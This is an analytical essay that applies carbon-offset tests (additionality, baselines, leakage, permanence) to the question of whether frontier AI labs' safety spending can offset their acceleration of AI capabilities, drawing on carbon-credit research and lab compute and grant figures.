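# Can frontier AI labs offset capability acceleration with safety spending and commitments?

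## What would it mean to offset capability acceleration?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They compete to make their models more capable, which may bring powerful AI closer. They also fund their own safety research, give grants to outside researchers and publish commitments about how they will develop and release their models. Some people argue that this safety work makes up for the acceleration. They are treating it as an offset, a good done elsewhere that is claimed to cancel a harm someone continues to cause. The most familiar offsets are for carbon emissions. For example, an airline passenger pays to protect a forest and counts the emissions from the flight as cancelled. Buyers and critics of carbon offsets have developed tests for such claims, and the same tests apply to AI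 with some adjustment.

### Capability research and safety research

A lab's main input is compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a lab's use of compute into running models for customers, capability research (work meant to make AI models able to do more) and safety research (work meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm). All three draw on the same chips, so compute used for one is not available for the others. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Both papers assume a lab that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. These shares do not come from any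 lab's accounts.

In practice, capability and safety research are hard to separate. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defined capability research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task. It divided safety research into developing new training methods that make models more honest and less harmful, and testing whether those methods work. The new methods often have commercial value too. Anthropic gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and their ratings are used to train it. The company counted this as safety research but acknowledged that people in the field dispute the label.

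### Why speed might be a harm, and why it might not

People worry about acceleration because researchers need time to learn how to control AI systems, which become more dangerous as they become more capable. If a capability arrives earlier, people will know less about handling it when it arrives.

Gan formalizes this for a future period in which AI takes over more and more of AI research. In the model, danger accrues every month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, and each time a lab trains a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger at every later capability level. With Gan's chosen numbers, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at each later level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Acceleration leaves less time for that research.

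Gan calls the danger removed by one more month of delay the "value of a month". It is a change in cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, so it does not convert directly to percentage points of probability. If development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a month is worth 8.3 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, a month is worth 1.7 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as the upper end of a range. Surveys of AI researchers, which ask a less specific question, report medians of 5 to 10 percent. The harm from a month of acceleration therefore depends heavily on a prior, disputed judgement about how dangerous AI is.

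People inside the labs share some of the worry. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the idea of "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes.

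Others think that acceleration does little or no harm. Their simplest argument is that if AI will speed up medicine and science, people who are ill now lose something with every month of delay, and avoiding a small risk may not justify that loss. Anthropic's 2023 statement allowed for "optimistic scenarios" in which existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient and catastrophic failures are very unlikely.

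Another argument is that speed can lower the danger itself. This happens in Gan's model if the danger per month is the same at every level of capability and training a stronger model adds none of its own, because going slowly then only lengthens the exposure. Gan also cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who show that faster technological development can reduce total risk when staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. Stronger models might also make safety research more productive, in which case some of that research could wait for them. Gan tests this last idea in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and finds that waiting helps only if both stronger models raise the productivity of safety research and knowledge gained early would have faded in the meantime. Even when that productivity tripled over the period, the best time for a pause to learn did not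 change.

Delaying AI progress by a month may have large, small or negative value. If the value is negative, a lab that speeds up AI has nothing to offset, so the question of offsetting arises only for someone who thinks acceleration does at least some harm.

### Explicit and implicit offset claims

Some individuals do speak of offsets. In a March 2023 forum post, *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Jeffrey Ladish announced donations to two AI safety organisations that together matched two years of payments to OpenAI. A commenter in another forum discussion, *Cancelling GPT subscription*, proposes that people who pay for ChatGPT keep it and fund safety efforts, which would "more than offset the harm". Both explicitly name a harm and a payment meant to cancel it.

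Labs do not usually describe safety work as offsetting acceleration. In 2023 Anthropic wrote of a "difficult trade-off" and a "balancing act". It argued that research on the most serious dangers needs large models, but that safety-minded work on large models could itself hasten dangerous technology. It added that it generally did not publish its capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. Anthropic plainly regarded acceleration as a downside, but it did not say that any amount of safety research would offset it.

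In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic. He listed things that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do, such as setting good practices for evaluating danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting appropriate regulation. He judged that their value "outweighs" the harm of Anthropic's marginal part in worsening the race and accelerating timelines. He was speaking for himself, and he wrote that he was less sure than he would like to be that the company does good on balance.

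This is an implicit claim that safety benefits more than offset acceleration, but it includes no quantities and no rate for converting one into the other. It is also broader than a claim about research spending, since a lab could do good on balance in ways that a count of researchers would miss, such as supporting regulation, which may matter more than any number of papers.

The carbon vocabulary is therefore an analyst's tool, and a lab that fails its tests has not broken a promise. It is still fair to apply it to the implicit claim, because anyone who says that a lab's good outweighs its acceleration must answer the same factual questions as the seller of a carbon credit. Carlsmith had already begun to do so by comparing the present AI landscape with one without Anthropic, which carbon accountants would call a baseline.

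### The terms, with a flight and a wood

Suppose a passenger's flight emits one tonne of carbon dioxide, and ten trees in a wood hold the same amount. The passenger pays the wood's owner to leave ten trees standing, and in return gets a credit for one tonne. A credit is a certified unit of benefit that a buyer may set against their own harm.

The credit is worth something only if it meets the test of additionality, meaning that the benefit would not have occurred without the payment or pledge. Judging this requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, called the baseline. The owner says that all ten trees were due for felling, but six stand on a slope too steep for the machines and were never at risk, so the payment saved four. If the owner knew about the slope and left it out, that is baseline inflation, which means choosing a counterfactual that makes the benefit look larger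 than it is.

The sawmill still has orders to fill, so it buys one extra tree from the wood next door. This is leakage, which is harm that the offsetting activity causes or moves outside the account, and it reduces the payment's net savings to three trees. Five years later a fire burns those three, while carbon dioxide from the flight is still in the air. The offset lacked permanence, which requires the benefit to last as long as the harm it is meant to cancel. Third-party verification means that someone independent of the claimant checks the claimed benefit. A forester with no stake in the sale could have walked the slope and seen that most of the trees were never at risk.

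A lab that funds safety research to offset its capability research is like a passenger who pays to protect a wood to offset a flight. If the lab funds researchers who would have done the same work at a university, it adds no more than the passenger does by protecting trees that nobody would have cut down. A safety technique that also makes models more capable is a form of leakage, and one that works on this year's models but fails on next year's is not a permanent offset. An outsider who wants to verify any of this needs records that the lab holds.

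The comparison with carbon offsets fails because months of acceleration and years of safety research have no common measure until somebody supplies an exchange rate. An airline passenger can subtract the carbon dioxide held in a tree from the carbon dioxide emitted by the flight, since both are tonnes of the same substance.

### An account in months

The following formula puts these pieces together:

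N = e(S − S₀) − L − A

A is acceleration, the number of months earlier that a given level of AI capability arrives because of one lab's work. S is the safety work that the lab pays for, in researcher-years (one person working full time for a year). S₀ is the part of S that would have happened anyway, so S − S₀ is the additional work. The exchange rate e is the number of months of acceleration that one additional researcher-year cancels. L is leakage, in months. N is the balance, and the offset succeeds if N is zero or more.

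An additional researcher-year cancels a month of acceleration if it lowers the danger as much as a month of delay would have. In Gan's terms, e is the hazard that a researcher-year removes, divided by the value of a month. With a month worth 8.3 percent and an e of one twentieth of a month per researcher-year, each researcher-year lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.4 percent. Nobody has measured such a quantity directly. People who need a rate tend to assume one, as a commenter in the forum thread *Jacob Watts's Quick takes* did when they supposed that equal percentage increases in safety and capability spending cancel out.

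The formula simplifies in other ways. It weights every month equally, but in Gan's main scenario three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period, so a month gained late could matter far more than one gained early. It has no separate term for permanence, so work whose benefit fades has to be given a lower e. It also leaves out verification, because that affects how far anyone should trust the inputs.

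In an invented example, a lab pays for 100 researcher-years of safety work and has brought AI capabilities forward by 3 months. The exchange rate is one twentieth of a month per researcher-year. In the first column of figures, all of the safety work is additional and leakage is left out. In the second, 60 of the 100 researcher-years would have happened anyway, and the work itself sped up capabilities by half a month.

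| Invented figures | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work paid for, S (researcher-years) | 100 | 100 |
| Would have happened anyway, S₀ (researcher-years) | 0 | 60 |
| Acceleration cancelled, e(S − S₀) (months) | 5 | 2 |
| Leakage, L (months) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Acceleration, A (months) | 3 | 3 |
| Balance, N (months) | +2 | −1.5 |

The lab appears to have a 2-month surplus, but after the corrections it has a 1.5-month shortfall, with the same spending and staff. The baseline accounts for 3 months of the difference, and leakage for the other half month. To break even after the corrections, the lab would need 70 additional researcher-years. If 60 would have happened anyway, it would have to pay for 130 in all.

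The result is just as sensitive to A, which needs its own baseline, the date the same capabilities would have arrived if the lab had never existed. If rivals would have reached them only one month later, A is 1, and the corrected calculation gives a net gain of half a month.

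## Why have most carbon offsets fallen short?

In the invented example, correcting for the baseline and leakage removed 70 percent of the benefit the lab had counted. Similar corrections to real carbon credits usually remove more. Crediting programmes have issued more than five billion credits, and researchers have tested enough of them to show how offset claims tend to go wrong.

### How a carbon credit is made

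A credit starts with a project, such as a wind farm or a patrolled forest. The developer picks a methodology, a rulebook approved by a crediting programme, and uses it to set the project's baseline emissions. Once the project is running, the developer measures its actual emissions and subtracts them from the baseline, along with an allowance for leakage. An outside auditor checks the figures. The programme then enters one credit in its registry for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. To use a credit, a buyer retires it, which takes it off the market, and counts the tonne against its own emissions.

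The two largest programmes grew out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for reductions in developing countries. Joint Implementation worked much the same way between countries that both had targets. Together they issued 63 percent of all credits. Most of the rest came from independent programmes such as Verra and Gold Standard, whose customers are largely companies that buy credits voluntarily.

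In *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, a review of the research, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) argue that developers, auditors, programmes and buyers all have little reason to insist on quality. Developers earn more credits when the baseline is high, and they choose and pay their own auditors. Programmes compete for developers and collect a fee on each credit, while buyers can claim the same tonne from a cheap credit as from a good one. The 20 companies that retired the most credits between 2020 and 2023 got 87 percent of them from project types with a high risk of overstatement. Auditors often let weak claims through. One firm audited the projects behind 78 percent of Joint Implementation credits, and in a random sample, 77 percent of the projects it approved had made implausible claims of additionality.

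### How many credits were real

The broadest estimate comes from Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They searched about 65,000 papers for experiments and careful observational studies that compared projects with a credible benchmark, and kept 65. Of these, 14 evaluated a total of 2,346 projects that sold credits. These projects accounted for almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. The other 51 studies examined similar interventions that sold no credits, and the team used them only to interpret the results.

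For each project the team calculated an "offset achievement ratio":

achievement ratio = additionality × (baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage) ÷ credits issued

Additionality is scored here from 0, for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, to 1, for one that would not have. A project that saved 50 tonnes and received 100 credits has a ratio of real reductions to credits of 50 percent. Across the whole sample, fewer than 16 percent of credits represented real reductions. The shortfall was 812 million tonnes, more than Germany emits in a year.

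| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68 percent | A few plants in the CDM and in Russia |
| Avoided deforestation | 25 percent | 48 projects |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial waste gas | 16 percent | Plants in Russia |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11 percent | 52 projects |
| Wind power | No significant reduction | 1,494 credited projects in China |
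| Improved forest management | No significant reduction | 106 projects in the United States |

These figures may still overstate how well offsets work, because they leave out permanence and double counting, in which buyer and seller both claim the same tonne. But researchers may have focused on types of project that already looked suspect, so the 16 percent figure may not hold for the four-fifths of credits that nobody has tested this way. Drawing on a wider literature, Romm and colleagues similarly find that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more, and that the problem has persisted through two decades of attempted reform.

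### Additionality: wind farms in India

To get credits from the CDM, the developer of a wind farm had to show that the project would earn an acceptable rate of return only with income from the credits. Developers supplied the figures themselves, and the officials who reviewed the figures often had no way to check them.

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that does not depend on those figures. It covers 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had registered with the CDM. It looks for registered farms that were plainly better investments than an unsubsidised farm completed in the same state and year, because they were larger, windier and closer to the grid. If investors were willing to build the worse farm without credits, they would very likely have built the better one too. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received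 CDM support. That same year, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without any, on a less windy site farther from a substation.

Of the 476 registered farms, 257 failed this test, and they held 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. These figures are minimums because the method catches only the most obvious cases. Choosing farms by lottery would have sent fewer credits to those that failed. Calel and colleagues estimate that the wasted credits raised global emissions by 28 million tonnes, assuming that buyers used them to emit more.

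An unsubsidised farm might have had some hidden advantage, such as a better turbine or a more experienced developer. The team therefore repeated the comparison within villages, turbine manufacturers and types of developer, and the result held. To make up the loss, each credit from the remaining farms would have had to represent 2.12 tonnes instead of one.

Wind farms make most of their money by selling electricity, so income from carbon credits rarely decides whether anyone builds them. Similarly, an AI lab already has a reason to pay for any safety work that helps sell its models, so it might have done that work without a commitment to offset.

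### Baseline inflation: forests under little threat

Developers of forest projects have usually predicted future clearing from past clearing in a reference area they chose themselves, and left the prediction unchanged for about ten years. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) compared such predictions with what happened later. For each project, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas in the same country that had been losing forest at the same pace before the project began. They used later clearing in those areas to estimate how much forest the project area would have lost without protection.

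Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact* reports that, in the final version, only 8 of 26 projects showed any evidence of reducing deforestation. Developers had expected the 18 projects with enough data to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but only about 5.4 million, or 6.1 percent, represented real reductions. West and colleagues suggest that developers forecast badly, that fixed baselines went out of date, and that some developers exaggerated to sell more credits, but they did not say how much each factor contributed.

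Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) sharply criticized the study in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. One of them sat on an advisory group at Verra, which had certified the projects. They objected that the satellite data missed much of the clearing in drier African forests, and that some comparison areas were poor matches. For a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four comparison areas were savanna woodland. By their stricter tests, the synthetic controls failed for 24 of 30 sites. They also found calculation errors, but correcting these raises the share of real credits only from 6.1 to 9.8 percent. The objections about data and matching matter more, because either problem could hide a project's success.

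Later work has answered much of this. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects, which used several methods and sources of satellite data. Developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The average project's ratio was lower, at 4.1, because some of the largest sellers exaggerated most. The satellite data did not explain the gap. Inside the project areas, an independent dataset showed more clearing than the developers had reported, a median of 0.26 percent a year against 0.17 percent. The team could not repeat this check in the reference areas because the developers had not published clearing rates for them.

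The reference areas were a large part of the problem. In the 17 projects that published maps, the reference areas tended to be less forested and easier to reach than the forests they were compared with. At one project in Peru, the average travel time was 13.8 hours to the reference area and 25.5 hours to the project. People clear forest they can get to, so the comparison made the protected forest look more threatened than it was.

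West also co-wrote the two syntheses, by Probst and by Swinfield, so they are not fully independent confirmations. But a separate team, Tang and colleagues, studied 52 forest projects in 2025 and concluded that 13.2 percent of tradable credits were real, according to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested whether local factors missing from the data could explain the gap, and judged it unlikely that they fully do. The exact share remains uncertain. For 26 projects that two research groups both assessed, one group's estimates averaged 10.5 percent and the other's 18.5 percent.

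### Perverse incentives: waste gas made for burning

Factories that make certain refrigerants also produce HFC-23, a greenhouse gas thousands of times as potent as carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne of it earns thousands of credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At such prices, a plant could profit by making more waste gas to burn.

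Some industrial plants generated extra waste gas and earned carbon credits for destroying it. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, describes a study of four Russian plants in Joint Implementation. At one plant, the rate at which production generated SF6 rose from a historical 2 percent to 16.9 percent after the plant began to claim credits. The plants burned the extra gas, so the gas itself did not harm the climate, but buyers emitted more because they held credits for destroying gas that would otherwise never have existed. Three of the four projects had lost their safeguards against generating extra gas, and the fourth never had any. Joint Implementation left most approvals to the host country, and 97 percent of its credits reached the market without international review.

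International supervision did not remove the incentive to produce extra waste gas for credits. The CDM had a supervisory board, yet Lambert Schneider showed in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that its plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it.

### Leakage: logging that moves elsewhere

In California's offset programme, forest owners earn credits by logging less. The programme deducts 20 percent for logging that moves to other forests, but Romm and colleagues cite published studies of American timber that support a deduction of 80 percent or more. Owners who spare trees holding 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide can therefore earn 80 credits, when the higher deduction would leave them with at most 20.

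Timing makes the error worse because most of these projects take credit for a large cut in logging in the first year but spread the deduction for leakage over a century. Romm and colleagues estimate the combined overstatement at a factor of two to five.

Developers elsewhere have deducted even less. Of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru examined in a 2022 study, 29 claimed no leakage, 28 subtracted a median of 6 percent for it, and the rest gave no data. The true rates are hard to establish because nobody can trace a tree felled in one country to a tree spared in another. Romm and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no accurate and repeatable method for measuring them. That uncertainty is a reason for developers to make large deductions.

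### Permanence: fires and buffer pools

To cover the risk of fire and other losses, crediting programmes make forest projects put some of their credits into a shared reserve called a buffer pool. If a fire destroys a credited forest, the programme cancels credits from the pool to replace the ones the fire undid. The pool can run out if projects contribute too few credits for the risks they carry.

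Forest projects seem to contribute too few credits to buffer pools, the reserves meant to cover lost carbon. Probst and colleagues cite an analysis by Holm and colleagues, who used recent science to redo the risk assessments of 57 forest projects and found that developers had received an average of 26.5 percent more credits than proper risk management would have allowed. In 2022, Badgley and colleagues called California's buffer pool "severely undercapitalized". Climate change adds to the strain by making fire, drought and pests more likely across many forests at once.

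An excess of 26.5 percent is small compared with a tenfold error in the baseline, but the errors multiply. Even an intact forest may not last long enough, because much of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stays in the air for centuries. Researchers have commonly treated 100 years of storage as adequate, but few forest projects promise that. Some researchers now argue that carbon from fossil fuels needs to be stored for 1,000 years or longer.

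### Does it help to meter the benefit?

HFC-23 projects did far better than the others. A possible reason is that a plant can meter the gas at a pipe, while a forest developer has to infer how much clearing would have happened without the project. Evidence from cookstoves gives this idea some support. Most stove projects use surveys or laboratory tests to estimate how much fuel households save. In a randomised trial in India, 40 percent of households given an efficient stove also kept using their old one, and fuelwood use did not fall significantly. Probst and colleagues report that the one methodology that meters stove or fuel use directly has the lowest risk of over-crediting.

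Every carbon credit depends on the difference between what happened with a project and what would have happened without it, but a meter can measure only what happened. SF6 can be metered because it passes through a pipe, yet only 16 percent of SF6 credits represented real reductions. Wind farms meter all the electricity they sell, but the studies found no significant reduction in emissions from them.

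The waste-gas projects had an advantage on that second point because, without a regulation or a subsidy, a factory gains nothing by burning its waste gas. The burning was therefore very likely additional. Wind farms, by contrast, could earn money by selling electricity. HFC-23 projects probably did better than SF6 projects because their operators inflated baselines less. SF6 plants generated up to 85 times as much waste gas as standard values would predict. But the 68 percent figure is based on very few plants, and another study, described by Carbon Pulse, found that over-crediting at some HFC-23 plants may have cancelled out under-crediting at others.

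Metering therefore helps most when nobody has another reason to do the work and the operator cannot raise the baseline. Some landfill methane capture projects may come close to meeting both conditions. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* by Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) rated only one of the six largest project types well overall: the removal of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, which is another type of industrial gas project.

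A lab's safety work resembles a wind farm that sells carbon offsets, because it is hard to tell whether either would have been funded anyway. An accountant with access to the lab's books could count the researcher-years spent on safety, but couldn't tell from that count how many the lab would have paid for without trying to offset anything.

### Can reform rescue offsets?

Defenders of carbon markets say that imperfect credits have still done good. Swinfield and colleagues found that 36 of the 44 projects they studied lost less forest than comparable areas did, although the difference was statistically clear for only 12. In the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, co-author Julia Jones argues that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". Tropical forest protection is underfunded, and the researchers would rather programmes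 issued far fewer credits at a higher price than abandon the market.

This is a good argument for funding forests, but a weaker one for offsetting. At Swinfield and colleagues' ratio, a company that emits 11 tonnes and retires 11 credits has cancelled about one tonne. The credits lower net emissions by about one tonne if the company would have emitted the 11 tonnes anyway, but raise them by about ten if it emitted them only because it could buy credits. Industry reports say that companies that buy offsets cut their own emissions faster than those that don't. Romm and colleagues reply that this is only a correlation, and cite an analysis of 89 companies that found no significant difference in climate ambition between the two groups. Some reformers would keep the payments but drop the claim that they cancel emissions.

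Others hope to raise quality. In 2023 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an industry-backed body, published principles for good credits and began to approve or reject methodologies. Two members of its expert panel resigned in November 2024 because they thought the forest methodologies it had endorsed did not adequately address over-crediting, additionality and permanence. Ratings agencies, which grade individual projects for prospective buyers, could also encourage better projects, but only if buyers will pay more for them, and so far the largest buyers have mostly chosen cheap credits.

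A more radical option is to sell only permanent removals, such as carbon dioxide that machines take from the air and store underground. Romm and colleagues favour this because it is easier to establish that a removal is additional, but they doubt that permanent removal can grow quickly. Direct air capture and its main rival, power plants that burn biomass and bury the carbon, together removed 0.001 percent of global emissions in 2023. The amount buried also needs checking, since faulty equipment at Sleipner, a Norwegian storage site, led to over-reporting of about 30 percent between 2017 and 2021.

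Verra and Gold Standard no longer register new wind farms in most countries, though a newer programme, the Global Carbon Council, still accepts them. Verra has largely phased out its first generation of forest methodologies, but their replacements were not yet fully in use in April 2026. The poor results above therefore come mostly from credits issued under the old rules, and researchers have had little chance to test credits issued under the new ones. Swinfield and colleagues think it essential that people with a stake in the result stop doing the assessments and that developers have less choice of method. But they do not consider these steps enough unless programmes also wait to see what happened in comparable forests before they issue credits.

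The new international market under the Paris Agreement has changed less. Its rules require credits to be additional and to account for leakage, as earlier rules did, and Romm and colleagues expect it to admit hundreds of millions of old CDM credits. Economists writing on VoxDev, a development research site, say new programmes in China and India also allow trading under rules similar to the CDM's.

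## How much safety work do labs pay for, and how much of it is extra?

Calculating a lab's offset starts with S, the researcher-years of safety work the lab pays for, and subtracts S₀, the part that would have happened anyway. There is little evidence about S, and most of it concerns computing power rather than people. S₀ is even harder to estimate because it depends on what would have happened if the lab had not wanted to offset anything.

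### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Gan, the estimate relies on best-effort labels of how the compute was used. Anthropic does not normally break down its compute by use. Gan quotes its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public share sale, where the company explains that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

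One week may not be typical. A lab in the middle of a large training run will have a lower safety share than a lab testing a finished model before release. The share also depends on how work is labeled. Moving a disputed method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback from one category to the other could change the 6 percent even if the work stayed the same. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds up even when companies reframe their work to avoid the capability label. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's safety share might well be lower under their definition than under its own labels.

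On the other hand, safety's share of compute probably understates the effort labs put into it. Much safety research examines or tests an existing model, which usually takes less compute than training a new one, so safety could have a larger share of a lab's researchers than of its chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving its models. If $1 billion of the second sum paid for researchers, a fifth of whom worked on safety, and safety also received 6 percent of the compute, it would have received about $450 million of the $5.1 billion spent on compute and researchers, or 9 percent.

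Headcounts would be more useful because the account is measured in researcher-years, but they are hard to find and soon go out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people at the company were still working mainly on the safety of human-level or stronger AI, down from about 30.

Publication counts are a poor measure of safety spending. Just over half of the posts on Anthropic's *Research* page (124 of 232) come from its teams for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (studying how models work internally) and stress-testing. That share is many times higher than the compute estimate because, as Anthropic has said, it generally does not publish its capability research.

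Anthropic's estimate also covers only a small part of the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of each lab's computing power at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceX's AI division. Anthropic had about a fifth of the five labs' total. The estimates do not separate safety research from other work, and the other four labs may average less than Anthropic's 6 percent, because Anthropic has made safety more central to its public identity than most of its rivals have.

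### What the rest of the compute is for

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). From the same filing, Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in that period, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. At least 73 percent went elsewhere, which is about $6.5 billion if Gan's estimate covers the same costs as the $8.945 billion figure.

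At OpenAI, by contrast, the share of compute spending that goes to research and development fell from about 70 percent in 2024 to roughly half in 2025. Epoch AI cites press reports that in 2024 the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, against $1.8 billion on running models for users. Research and development still got more money in 2025 because the total grew so fast. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so half of the 2025 budget would have been around $8 billion, compared with $4 billion for research and development in 2024.

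The compute that labs don't use to serve customers covers more than capability research. Anthropic's 73 percent includes safety research, free use of its models, and use by its own staff, which may range from writing contracts to writing training code. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of the accounts a lab might publish, with separate lines for idle chips (7 percent) and for classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests (4 percent). The customer share can also contribute to capabilities. In the example, customers use 19 percent of the compute, but the lab trains its next model on some of what that work produces.

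Outsiders also can't identify capability research by looking for large training runs. Epoch AI finds that final training runs, which produce the models companies release, use only a small fraction of research and development compute. Much of the rest goes to experiments, and a safety experiment may look much like a capability experiment from outside.

If the July share held for the whole half-year and all of the $6.5 billion went to research, safety research used roughly $390 million of compute. Excluding free users and internal use would lower that estimate. Safety received 6 percent of research and development compute, so other work received about 16 times as much.

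### Grants, funds and pledges

Labs and their founders also give money to outsiders, but the grants that clearly pay for safety research are small. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million, partly paid for by philanthropists. Two months later OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Together these come to less than $30 million, which is less than Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost per day in the first half of 2026 (about $49 million).

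The larger sums are mostly promises, and their purposes are broader than safety work. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion in October 2025 to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand problems AI creates. Anthropic has announced $200 million for economic research. It also plans a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5 percent of its shares, but this still needs approval. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

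| Source of money | Amount | Status | Is it safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Initial funding announced in 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI's grants with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Announced in 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Committed in 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Promised | A part of it may be |
| Anthropic's economic research | $200 million | Announced | No |
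| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of shares | Awaiting approval | Depends on what it funds |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 80 percent of each founder's equity | Promised | Depends on what they fund |

Research on how AI affects wages may be useful to governments, but it is not safety research because it does not make AI models less likely to cause serious harm. Curing a disease would do great good, but it would not reduce the danger from an AI system that arrives too early, so it cannot offset months of acceleration. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It sorts the company's goals under five headings, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Prosperity and sharing AI's benefits have separate headings. Some work falls between safety and these broader benefits. For example, the report describes how security teams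 used Anthropic's model Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fixing them does not change the model, but it gives attackers who use AI fewer targets.

The timing of safety spending matters as well as the amount. In Gan's model, early safety research is worth more than late research. If a lab devotes a constant share of its compute to safety by giving customers less, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57.7 percent. If it does more of the research early, with the same total loss to customers, the chance falls to 51 percent. A founder who sells shares and gives the money away in ten years may be too late to help with the systems that made the shares valuable. Pledges of equity also grow with the company's value, which depends largely on how fast its models improve, so founders will have the most to give if their company has sped AI up a great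 deal.

### Commercial reasons for safety work

Many customers want some of the same things as safety researchers. A company that uses an AI model for payroll needs it to follow instructions, admit mistakes and refuse to send salary details to a stranger. Visible failures can also be expensive. Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after the Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. Even a lab that cared only about profit would pay people to prevent such failures, so their work belongs in S₀ in the offset account.

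The commercial incentive is weaker for the dangers that acceleration makes worse. If people lost control of an AI system, everyone would suffer, and the lab would bear only part of the harm. Customers complain every day about models that make things up, but they cannot complain about a failure that will first appear in a system two generations from now. We would therefore expect a profit-seeking lab to do plenty of work on everyday reliability and too little on rare or distant catastrophes.

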